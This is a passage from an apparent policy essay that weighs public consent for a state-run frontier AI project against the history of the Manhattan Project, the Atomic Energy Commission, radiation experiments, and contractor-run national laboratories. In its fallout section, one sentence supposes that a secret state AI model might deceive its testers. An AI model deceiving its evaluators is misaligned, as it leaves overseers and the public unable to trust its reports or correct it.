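Newer polls mostly ask about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that between 55% and 77% of adults in five national polls from 2026 said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was moving too fast, and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data,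 2026) reports that 73% of respondents in a September Quinnipiac University poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures don't show whom people want in charge, but they do suggest which goals for a state project the public might support. A government that took over the laboratories to beat China would be speeding up AI development that most people already think is too fast. A promise to use its control to slow development could appeal to that majority, if people believed it. Convincing them would be difficult, because the AP-NORC poll also found little confidence in either party to manage AI.

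Groups with a stake in the answer paid for some of the other polling. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for government action on AI, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026. It announced the results in *New Polling*, under the headline that battleground voters want guardrails. The sample covered only those eight states, so it does not represent the whole country.

A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters comes closest to the question of consent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that voters in both parties said the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The pollsters worked for Who Decides, a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry spent heavily against him. Gioino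 reports that the organization hopes to raise $30 million before the 2028 election.

Few people would pick billionaires over the public, whatever they thought of AI. Voters could also have taken a public decision to mean almost anything from a referendum to a federal takeover. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so a government could probably make considerable progress toward regulating or running the laboratories before most of them noticed.

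## The Manhattan Project: approval after the fact

The United States built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945 without telling the public or, with a few exceptions, Congress. In March 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized an Army-led effort in a short note that demanded "absolute secrecy". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials came to read this as an order to hide even the secret's existence. That December, Roosevelt approved full-scale factories. The itemized plans came to $500 million, and the project eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

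The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the scientists who ran the early research wanted the Army in charge partly because they thought it could best enforce secrecy in wartime. Aschenbrenner wants a state AI project for much the same reason.

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, plants at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. By February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, according to Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Patterson, the under secretary of war, handled much of the project's money.

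### How Congress paid for it

The Army first paid for the project with money that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and for a vague budget line called "Expediting Production". By 1944 it needed new funds, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organizer, briefed the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House leaders of both parties. Four senators, also from both parties, later received a similar briefing. Congress had 531 members, and these seven were the only ones let into the secret, according to Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*.

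According to Groves, whom Pry quotes, the House briefing thoroughly covered the costs, the schedule, the science and the likely power of the weapon. The three leaders approved without reservation and agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items.

Congress then voted $800 million in 1944 under the heading "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she read the floor debates in both chambers and found no one asking about it. One of the senators was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going.

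Some members of Congress noticed the project anyway. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated waste in the war effort, decided to visit the Hanford site. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman learned what he had been asking about only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard of a plan to break down the atom, and of a substance so powerful that a barrel of it would destroy Berlin. He threatened to attack the project's budget and air the rumors in public. Patterson and Groves met him and two colleagues the next day. Patterson told them the project was the department's most secret and most important, and that he himself did not know its nature. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of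 spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy the congressman for now.

Engel backed down. He eventually toured Oak Ridge, a visit Truman had to approve because Roosevelt had since died. Patterson's memorandum also describes a closed hearing two weeks earlier, at which officials told a House subcommittee that they had spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object.

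The Manhattan Project's leaders wanted to hide it from Germany, but Wellerstein writes that they also feared Congress. Congress could have stopped the project by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate, while Germany probably could not have stopped it even if it had found out. So one purpose of the secrecy was to prevent the kind of decision that consent requires.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy left almost everyone in Congress knowing far less about it than the Soviet government did. Project security opened more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), but Soviet agents still got out enough information to speed up Moscow's own bomb.

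### Residents, workers and people downwind

At Oak Ridge the government took thousands of acres of farmland without telling the residents or the governor of Tennessee why. Pry reports that more than 1,000 people had to leave with three weeks' notice and were paid $34 an acre. At Hanford the Army moved out about 1,500 residents of small farming towns, and the Wanapum, a Native American people, lost access to their fishing places on the Columbia River. At Los Alamos the Army took over a boys' boarding school and the land of homesteaders, most of them Hispanic. In 2004 Congress set up a $10 million fund for the homesteaders' families.

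These seizures were lawful, since a government may take land for public use if it pays the owner. Owners can normally argue about whether the use justifies the taking, but nobody would tell these owners what the use was.

Workers knew little more, because Groves divided the work so that each group saw only its own narrow problem, and officials told employees not to discuss their jobs with one another or at home. Most people who ran the machines at Oak Ridge did not know that they were enriching uranium. They had agreed to a wartime job, and many were later proud of it, but they could not have weighed its risks or purpose. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project also injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body handles it, generally without telling them. The patients' names and stories became widely known only in the 1990s.

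Groves (1945) reported to Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place at 5:30 a.m. on July 16, 1945, in a remote part of an air base in New Mexico. Ranching families lived within about 20 miles of the test. The Army gave them no warning and afterwards told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Fallout settled on the families' pastures and on the roofs from which many collected their drinking water. In 1990 Congress began to compensate people who had lived downwind of later tests in Nevada, but it did not include those downwind of Trinity until 2025.

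It isn't clear that a president approved the Trinity test. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, began by assuming that Roosevelt or Truman must have done so, but found the documentary record elusive.

### The scientists who objected

The best-informed critics worked inside the project. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in a secret memorandum that continued secrecy would fail and that only openness between countries could prevent a nuclear arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither.

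In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to witnesses from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Its signers also doubted that Americans, if they understood what the weapon did, would approve of their country being the first to use it on civilians. Four senior scientists on an official advisory panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the government went ahead without one.

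The physicist Leo Szilard then circulated a petition to Truman, and 70 scientists signed the final version. They asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition up the chain of command, where it moved slowly, and Truman apparently never saw it. Szilard's friend Edward Teller declined to sign. In a letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Teller wrote that it was not his place to decide how the military used the weapon. But he did feel entitled to demand an end to secrecy about the broad issues, so that the people could have the facts.

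The laboratory's managers also polled the Chicago scientists that July. Only 23 of the 150 who voted, or 15%, chose to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, according to Farrington Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase could cover anything from an empty bay to a naval base, so both supporters and opponents of military use could cite the result. The vote was secret, and the public didn't learn of the disagreement until after the bomb had been used.

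### The polls after Hiroshima

Americans learned of the project from a White House press release on August 6, 1945, the day of the attack on Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history that Groves had ordered in advance.

Gallup then asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Of those polled, 85% approved, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. Gallup (2005) dates the interviews to August 10–15, but a later Gallup article places the finding in a poll of August 24–29. The difference matters a little because Japan's surrender became public on August 14. Most respondents answered while the war was still on if the earlier dates are right, but they all knew it had been won if the later dates are.

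A poll for *Fortune* magazine, published that November, offered more choices. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1945) reports that 53.5% would have used the two bombs on cities as the government did, and another 22.7% wished it had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. Only 13.8% wanted a demonstration on an unpopulated area first, and 4.5% wanted no atomic bombs used at all. The Franck committee seems to have misjudged public opinion, although Americans still knew little about radiation sickness, and John Hersey's famous account of the survivors did not appear until 1946.

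These questions were about using the bomb, and none covered whether the government should have built it in secret. The closest evidence is two Gallup questions about the invention itself. In late August 1945, 69% called the bomb's development a good thing and 17% a bad thing. In December, 34% wished the bomb had never been discovered and 52% were glad it had been. That is much less enthusiasm than the 85% suggests, though the wording differs. There was also little sign of anger about the secrecy. In October, 71% wanted the United States to keep the secret of making bombs to itself instead of putting it under United Nations control, although 65% expected other countries to develop bombs anyway.

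Later polls show a large fall in approval by 1990, then little change for 25 years. What happened after that is harder to read.

| Date | Poll and question | Favorable | Unfavorable | No opinion or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Gallup, approve of using the bomb | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| July 1990 | Gallup, approve, looking back | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| July 1995 | Gallup, same question | 59% | 35% | 6% |
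| July 2005 | Gallup, same question | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| 2015 | Pew, use was justified | 56% | 34% | Option not offered |
| June 2025 | Pew, use was justified | 35% | 31% | About a third |

The last two rows come from the Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views on whether use of atomic* (2025). Among people who took a side, the share calling the bombings justified fell from about 62% in 2015 to about 53% in 2025. The drop among all respondents was larger, from 56% to 35%, but in 2015 Pew interviewed by telephone and did not offer "not sure" as an answer. In 2025, 48% of those 65 and over called the bombings justified, compared with 27% of those under 30, as did 51% of men and 20% of women.

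Many of these opinions are not firm. In *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, Sagan and Sinclair (2024) repeated the *Fortune* question with 2,000 Americans and found that 36.7% now wanted no atomic bombs used. They then reminded those respondents that Japan had refused to surrender and asked what the United States should do. Fewer than half of them chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government. Across the whole sample, 41.3% ended up willing to use an atomic bomb on at least one city, and more than a quarter said they didn't know.

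### Did victory make the project legitimate?

There is a reasonable case that the Manhattan Project was legitimate without prior public approval. Congress had declared war, and Roosevelt had won three presidential elections and won a fourth during the project. Congress also voted the money, and leaders of both parties knew what it was for. Vannevar Bush later defended the arrangement on the grounds that members of Congress trusted their leaders, who in turn trusted Stimson. Pry, who quotes him, thinks historians are wrong to say that Congress played no part. The project's founders also had a good reason for secrecy, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

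This case is strongest for 1942 and weakens with time. Germany had made little progress toward a bomb since the start of the war, and the Allies' fears lasted only until an intelligence mission reached Europe in 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, ending the war with Japan had replaced the German threat as the reason for the project. An informed Congress could at least have discussed this change. Voters might have discussed it in the 1944 election, but neither candidate could mention the subject, and voters elected a vice president who did not know that the bomb existed.

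The elected government also had less control than the chain of command suggests. *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025) says that the military chose when to strike, working from a list of recommended targets, and that Truman seems to have learned only afterwards how many civilians had died. Wellerstein told Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics that he came to doubt the usual story because of Truman's journal, which says the targets would be "soldiers and sailors", and not women and children. Historians still argue over how much Truman understood. But if Wellerstein is right, putting an elected president at the top of the chain of command did not guarantee that he knew what he was approving.

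The remaining argument for the project's legitimacy is that it succeeded. Approval in 1945 rested heavily on the belief that the bomb had shortened the war, and in the *Fortune* poll 53% thought Japan would otherwise have held out for six months or more. The project therefore had a lot of what Scharpf calls output legitimacy, but this is a flawed substitute for consent for two reasons. First, nobody could have known in 1942 that the project would succeed, so its success can't have given the government the right to start it. Second, the public judged the results largely on the government's word. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *“The Most Awful Responsibility” and “American Experience”* (2026) points out that the familiar account, in which the alternative was an invasion with terrible loss of life, derives from a 1947 magazine article by Stimson, the official who had kept Congress out.

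Hanford also released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in its first years, and people living nearby did not get the records until 1986. People who approved of the project in August 1945 did so while its harms at home were still mostly secret.

The war gave the government a fair reason to begin the project in secret, but the people most harmed by the secrecy, such as the ranchers near Trinity, never had a chance to consent.

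### What a frontier AI project would lack

Advocates who invoke the Manhattan Project for AI are borrowing from a situation that differs in at least three ways.

The first is the declared war, which supplied patriotism, press censorship and a willingness to defer that peacetime rivalry with China does not. When Rayburn caught one of the seven informed congressmen talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter didn't. Pry doubts that today's partisan Congress could sustain that kind of trust, even against an equally grave threat. The spending would also be harder to hide if Aschenbrenner is right that Congress would have to appropriate trillions.

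The Manhattan Project also had a single product. Officials could tell themselves, and the few congressmen they briefed, that the secrecy would end when the bomb was ready, and Groves could have a public history prepared in advance. Congress took up the control of atomic energy within months of the bomb's use. Frontier AI has no single product or comparable finishing date. The same model may be used to plan a military operation and to mark homework, and each model leads to the next, so a government that promised to explain itself when the work was done might never have to.

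Finally, hardly anyone in 1944 knew what the technology was. Elmer Thomas, one of the four senators briefed, recalled that he had never heard the word "fission". The public already uses AI products, and most people think that development is going too fast. The leading laboratories also have customers, shareholders and well-known staff, and the press would quickly report it if those staff disappeared to a secure site. A takeover would therefore be very difficult to hide, but it would be much easier to hide what the newest models could do. The companies already keep some models unreleased, and Edmondson found that senior members of the national security committees still tend to keep what they hear to themselves.

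## Civilian control of atomic energy and the national laboratories

Congress had paid for the atomic bomb mostly without knowing it. In the autumn of 1945 it began its first open debate on the atomic program, over whether soldiers or civilians should run it in peacetime, and after ten months Congress chose civilian control. Advocates of a civilian AI laboratory can reasonably cite this as a case of a democracy making such a choice in public. But the new civilian agency also kept much of its work secret, and over the next three decades it exposed many Americans to radiation without telling them.

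### The May-Johnson bill

The Army supported the first bill and helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945, the day Truman asked Congress for a law. It provided for nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator, and serving officers could hold any of these posts. The commission would write its own security rules, with heavy penalties for breaking them.

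May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, at first allowed a single day of hearings. Groves, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. According to Atomic Archive, several leading physicists accepted the bill, among them Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer. But the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

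Scientists at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange findings freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant still operating there. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center gives a different reason, the scientists' distrust of the military. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, several local groups and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) treats all of these as one movement. The scientists also had unusual prestige. A writer quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* called them "awesome creatures" for having built the bomb.

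Their protests flooded May's committee, which began to overhaul the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists thought nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation. Opponents of state ownership failed. Both main bills gave the government a monopoly on the dangerous materials, so Congress was choosing between two kinds of state project.

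### The McMahon bill and the Vandenberg amendment

Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill late in 1945. By then Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, chaired a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On December 20 McMahon introduced a substitute bill with a full-time commission and a much smaller role for the armed forces. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the lack of military officers. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the work was part-time, according to Atomic Archive.

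In a letter to McMahon (Truman Library, 1946), President Truman asked for a commission made up only of civilians. He also wanted the government alone to own and produce fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. He thought the drawbacks of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else have the material. He praised the hearings for giving the public a clearer idea of the problem, which the wartime project had never tried to do.

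Two weeks later, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic information, and security became the main issue. In March, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, persuaded the committee to add a military board with the right to review any of the commission's work that the board considered relevant to national defense. McMahon voted against it. TIME's *The Congress* described senators who thought they had nearly settled whether guardianship would be civilian or military, then found they had not.

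Reporters asked Truman about the amendment on March 14, according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1946). He hadn't read it, and he doubted that the public or even Congress clearly understood what civilian control meant. He thought the military should be consulted, but he considered it a mistake to think that "only the military can guard the national security."

After scientists and civic groups protested widely, Vandenberg accepted a narrower version, and the Senate passed the bill. The House then voted to put one military representative on the commission, but gave way when the Senate refused, according to TIME. Truman signed the law on August 1, 1946.

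| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time, officers eligible | Five, full-time | Five, full-time, civilians |
| Military role | Officers could run the program day to day | Small | Liaison committee with a right of appeal; an officer heads the weapons division |
| Information | Commission's own security rules, with heavy penalties | Free exchange of basic science | Secret unless the commission releases it |

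### What the law left to the military, and to secrecy

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission. Vandenberg's compromise gave the military a good deal of influence over the commission, but not a veto. The commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives on every matter the committee itself considered related to military applications. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could take it to the president, whose decision was final.

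The same clause in an AI law would reach much further. Making plutonium is a distinct activity, and in 1946 people could at least argue about where its military side ended. Almost any frontier model has military applications, so a liaison committee with the power to decide what counted as military could claim a say in nearly everything the project did.

Civilian custody of the weapons did not last either. Under Truman, the commission kept almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use a bomb too soon. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), covers the first break, in 1951, when Truman sent nine bombs to the Air Force during the Korean War. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon, as *The President and the Bomb* explains. The act had always let the president order such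 transfers, so Congress did not have to vote on the change.

McMahon's first draft had promised the free dissemination of basic scientific information, but the final law provided for "control" of it. The law created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what the commission chose to release. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, without the usual decision by an official to classify it, and lawyers later called it "born secret". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States carried a maximum penalty of death.

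Congress created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. The committee had a right to be kept fully informed, far more than the seven members of Congress briefed during the war could demand. But it became one of the strongest promoters of atomic energy, and ordinary citizens still saw only what the commission released.

### What the polls showed, and what they left out

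The polls of the time are a poor guide to whether the public preferred military or civilian control of atomic energy at home. Jackson's collection of national polls from the last three months of 1945 includes more than a dozen questions about the bomb, on subjects such as its use, the chance of another war and whether to share the secret, but none offers a choice between military and civilian control.

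Other answers in the same collection suggest that the military might have done well. When *Fortune*'s pollsters asked whether Pearl Harbor was due mainly to "the errors of military men" or "the errors of political men in Washington", 44% blamed the politicians and 21% the military. When Gallup asked people to name someone who had never held public office but might make a good president, General MacArthur came first with 26% and General Eisenhower second with 24%. However, people who admired a general did not necessarily want him to run a research program.

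Government ownership was also less alarming to Americans then than the word "nationalization" might suggest today, so the atomic monopoly would not have seemed very strange to them. In an October 1945 Gallup poll, 38% said the government should own electric power companies and 39% said it should not. For coal mines, the split was 38% to 49%.

But few people were following the issue closely. Only 2% named control of the atomic bomb as the country's most important problem that month, compared with 42% who named jobs. In a national survey from the 1940s, many people with an opinion on United Nations control of the bomb did not recognize what the issue meant (Eberhart 2020, later reposted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). A fifth of those who said they had voted in 1944 did not know what the United Nations was.

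Public opinion also varied a lot with the details. Large majorities wanted to keep the secret of the bomb in American hands, but people were much more open to inspection. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989) collects hundreds of surveys on nuclear weapons. In one from February 1947, 67% favored international control if it meant letting United Nations inspectors check every country, including the United States, and 19% opposed it. If it meant giving an international agency all the information it needed about atomic energy, 40% were in favor and 44% opposed. By October, support for inspectors had risen to 79%. These respondents distinguished between inspecting a secret program and publishing its secrets, and the public could do the same with AI.

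Graham also argues that interest groups and letters to newspapers reflect the opinions of less than a tenth of the public, and that politicians often mistake those opinions for everyone else's. People from this minority did most of the campaigning for civilian control. Their campaign led to an open debate, and elected legislators voted on the result, so the commission began with much more input legitimacy than the Manhattan Project. This does not show, however, that the American public chose civilian control.

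### One agency as builder, promoter and judge

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the country's nuclear program from the Army on January 1, 1947. It designed weapons, owned the factories, paid for much of the country's nuclear research and decided what the public could know about this work. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and required the commission to promote the new industry while also licensing its reactors and judging their safety.

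This conflict was even more serious in the commission's own programs, which had no outside regulator. From 1951 to 1962 the commission set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada. It preferred to test when the wind was blowing away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so the fallout tended to land on ranches and small towns in Nevada and Utah. The commission was also the main source of information about the danger, and it could not easily warn people without endangering public support for the tests.

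In the spring of 1953, after nuclear tests with unusually heavy fallout, thousands of sheep in Utah and Nevada died. The commission blamed poor nutrition and the cold. Ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge concluded that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

After fallout fogged Kodak's film and the company complained, the Atomic Energy Commission began telling film makers in advance where fallout was likely to go, Pat Ortmeyer and Arjun Makhijani reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1997. The commission gave dairy farmers no such notice, although milk was the main way radioactive iodine reached children. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range of roughly 11,000 to 212,000.

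The public found out about fallout anyway. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific made news around the world after it contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and measured the radioactive strontium in them. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes more than a decade of "profound nuclear fears", followed by widespread relief in July 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

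Outsiders could check the commission's claims because fallout landed on their roofs and got into their children's teeth, where it could be measured. A secret AI model would leave much less evidence. If a state project found that its model had deceived its testers, outsiders would have nothing comparable to measure.

### Experiments on people

The plutonium injections given to hospital patients, which began during the war, were part of a much larger set of experiments. In 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome named several of the patients, and President Clinton then appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Its 1995 report identified nearly 4,000 experiments the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. The sponsors included the Atomic Energy Commission, the armed forces and civilian health agencies.

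Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably did no physical harm. But many of the subjects had not meaningfully agreed to take part. At the Fernald School in Massachusetts, researchers fed radioactive iron and calcium to boys living there, along with their oatmeal. The letters asking parents for permission did not mention radiation. In Oregon and Washington, doctors funded by the commission irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners. The prisoners had signed consent forms and received small payments, but the committee doubted that they had understood the risks.

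In 1947 the commission's general manager wrote that researchers had to inform patients and obtain their agreement, but the committee found little evidence that he or his successors enforced this rule.

The same year, Colonel O. G. Haywood, a commission official, ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Those reasons had nothing to do with foreign enemies. Within months, the civilian commission had adopted the Manhattan Project's habit of keeping secrets from the American public. Congress had spent most of a year debating who should keep the secrets, but had hardly discussed how to check that each one was necessary, or who would do it.

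### Hanford after the Army left

Hanford went on making plutonium until the late 1980s. In December 1949, under civilian management, it deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in one night without warning the people downwind. That was hundreds of times more radioactive iodine than escaped in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The release was meant as practice for detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air.

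The plant also left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In 2025, the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. For decades, contractors poured less dangerous liquid waste straight into the ground because it was cheap, and no outside agency had the authority to stop them.

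It is less certain whether the iodine made people ill. A federally funded study of more than 3,000 people who had been children near Hanford found in 2002 that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. Many residents did not believe this finding. The study was large and careful, but the government had hidden the releases for almost 40 years, which made its reassurance much less credible.

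### The repairs

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing commercial reactors. Research and weapons production went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The change improved oversight of commercial reactors, since their regulator no longer had to promote them.

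The weapons plants, however, continued to regulate themselves. Congress did not create an independent board to review their safety until 1988, and the board could only make recommendations. The next year the Federal Bureau of Investigation raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs, to look for environmental crimes. The plant's operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

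An AI law could easily repeat the mistake of 1974 by setting up an independent regulator for commercial models and exempting the government's own project on national security grounds. The government's project would then have less supervision than commercial ones, even though it would be more secretive.

People harmed by the tests first went to court. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in ten cases of cancer, but an appeals court overturned the judgment three years later because the law does not allow suits over this kind of policy decision. Congress then apologized in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind of the Nevada site and later developed certain cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their cancer, which would have been impossible for nearly all of them. Uranium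 miners and people present at the tests could also claim compensation.

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act program had paid about $2.6 billion on more than 41,000 claims when Congress let it lapse in June 2024. A tax and spending law revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000, and extended eligibility to people downwind of the Trinity test. The law also covered people who had lived near radioactive waste from the weapons program in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, but it still excludes Hanford's downwinders. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

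The money mattered to the families who received it, and so did the official admission that they had been right. But compensation was a very slow remedy for the lack of consent. The first payments came about 40 years after the Nevada tests began, and New Mexico's residents waited 80 years. By then, most people who had been adults in 1945 had died.

Declassification did more to change what the public knew. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests and promised to open the records on human experiments. Most details of the program's first years became public only with this effort, according to Power Magazine, which describes secrecy as an obsession that survived the change from military to civilian management. But a later energy secretary could end this openness. The legal category of restricted data remains, and after a few years Congress slowed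 the release of old documents because it feared that weapons secrets were being released by accident.

The department also began setting up local advisory boards at its main cleanup sites in 1994. Hanford's board includes representatives of local governments, tribes, workers and environmental groups. It meets in public and gives the department written advice, which the department can reject. The boards gave critics regular access to officials, but only after the damage was done. They advise on cleanup, and residents have never had a comparable say in what the laboratories build.

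### Trust near the laboratories

A task force advising the energy secretary reported in 1993 that distrust of the Energy Department's handling of radioactive waste was widespread and not irrational. It expected that rebuilding trust would take sustained effort by several successive secretaries.

People who live near the sites are often more favorable than this might suggest. For a 2009 article, *NIMBY, CLAMP, and the Location of New Nuclear-Related Facilities*, Michael Greenberg of Rutgers University surveyed 2,101 people living within 50 miles of 11 major nuclear sites and 600 people elsewhere. About half favored putting new nuclear laboratories at existing nuclear sites. The strongest supporters were mostly white, male, educated and fairly well-off, and they were more likely than others to trust the people in charge.

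This is weak evidence of forgiveness. The laboratories and plants are large employers, and people who distrust them may have moved away or never moved in. The survey also did not follow the same people over time, so it cannot show whether compensation, declassification or the advisory boards raised anyone's trust.

National opinion had not turned against the institutions themselves. Sandia's *Public perspectives on nuclear security* (1998), based on surveys from 1993 to 1997, found that Americans wanted to spend less on developing and testing new nuclear weapons but more on the infrastructure that supports them. Sandia is a weapons laboratory, so it had an interest in that result.

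### Laboratories that the state owns and contractors run

The federal government owns the national laboratories but does not employ most of the people who work in them. This arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California ran Los Alamos and the chemical company Du Pont ran Hanford. Du Pont, which had been called a war profiteer after the First World War, took a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the arrangement and required contractors that produced fissionable material in the Atomic Energy Commission's plants to submit to frequent inspections, obey the commission's safety and security rules, and get permission to subcontract.

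The Department of Energy now owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The contractor may be a university, a company, a nonprofit or a partnership of these. The department owns the land and equipment, sets the goals and pays the costs, and usually also pays a fee that depends partly on a yearly performance review. The contractor hires the scientists and manages the work. Its staff are not civil servants, so it can pay them more and recruit them faster.

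This arrangement would be an obvious template for a state AI project, and the department already runs an AI program through these laboratories. A government could take ownership of a company's models and data centers, then hire the same company to keep running them. Most of the researchers would keep their jobs and be paid closer to their current salaries. The president could also truthfully tell one audience that the public owned the technology and another that bureaucrats were not running it.

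The government's main power over a contractor is the threat to replace it. This has worked reasonably well because the staff and equipment usually stay when the contractor changes. When Monsanto withdrew from the Oak Ridge laboratory in the late 1940s, Union Carbide took over. After a series of security and management failures at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 a partnership that included the University of California replaced the university as sole manager. The threat would be weaker in frontier AI because only a few companies could do the work, and researchers who disliked a new contractor could quickly leave for a rival firm.

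Contracting also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies but does not cover all of their contractors' records. The government has generally promised to pay for contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, and it paid the legal costs of Hanford's former operators through 25 years of lawsuits by people living downwind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has listed the department's contract management as high-risk since 1990. A few months after the raid on Rocky Flats, Rockwell sued the department, arguing that it could not fulfill its contract without breaking environmental law.

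## The Apollo program: a civilian project with divided support

In 1958, twelve years after creating the Atomic Energy Commission, Congress again had to choose between military and civilian control of a new technology. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the American rockets that might match it all belonged to the armed forces. Congress still gave most of the space program to a civilian agency, NASA. NASA ran Apollo, its program to land people on the Moon, in public from 1961 to 1972. The program succeeded, but for most of the 1960s more Americans opposed than supported paying for it.

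### Why space went to a civilian agency

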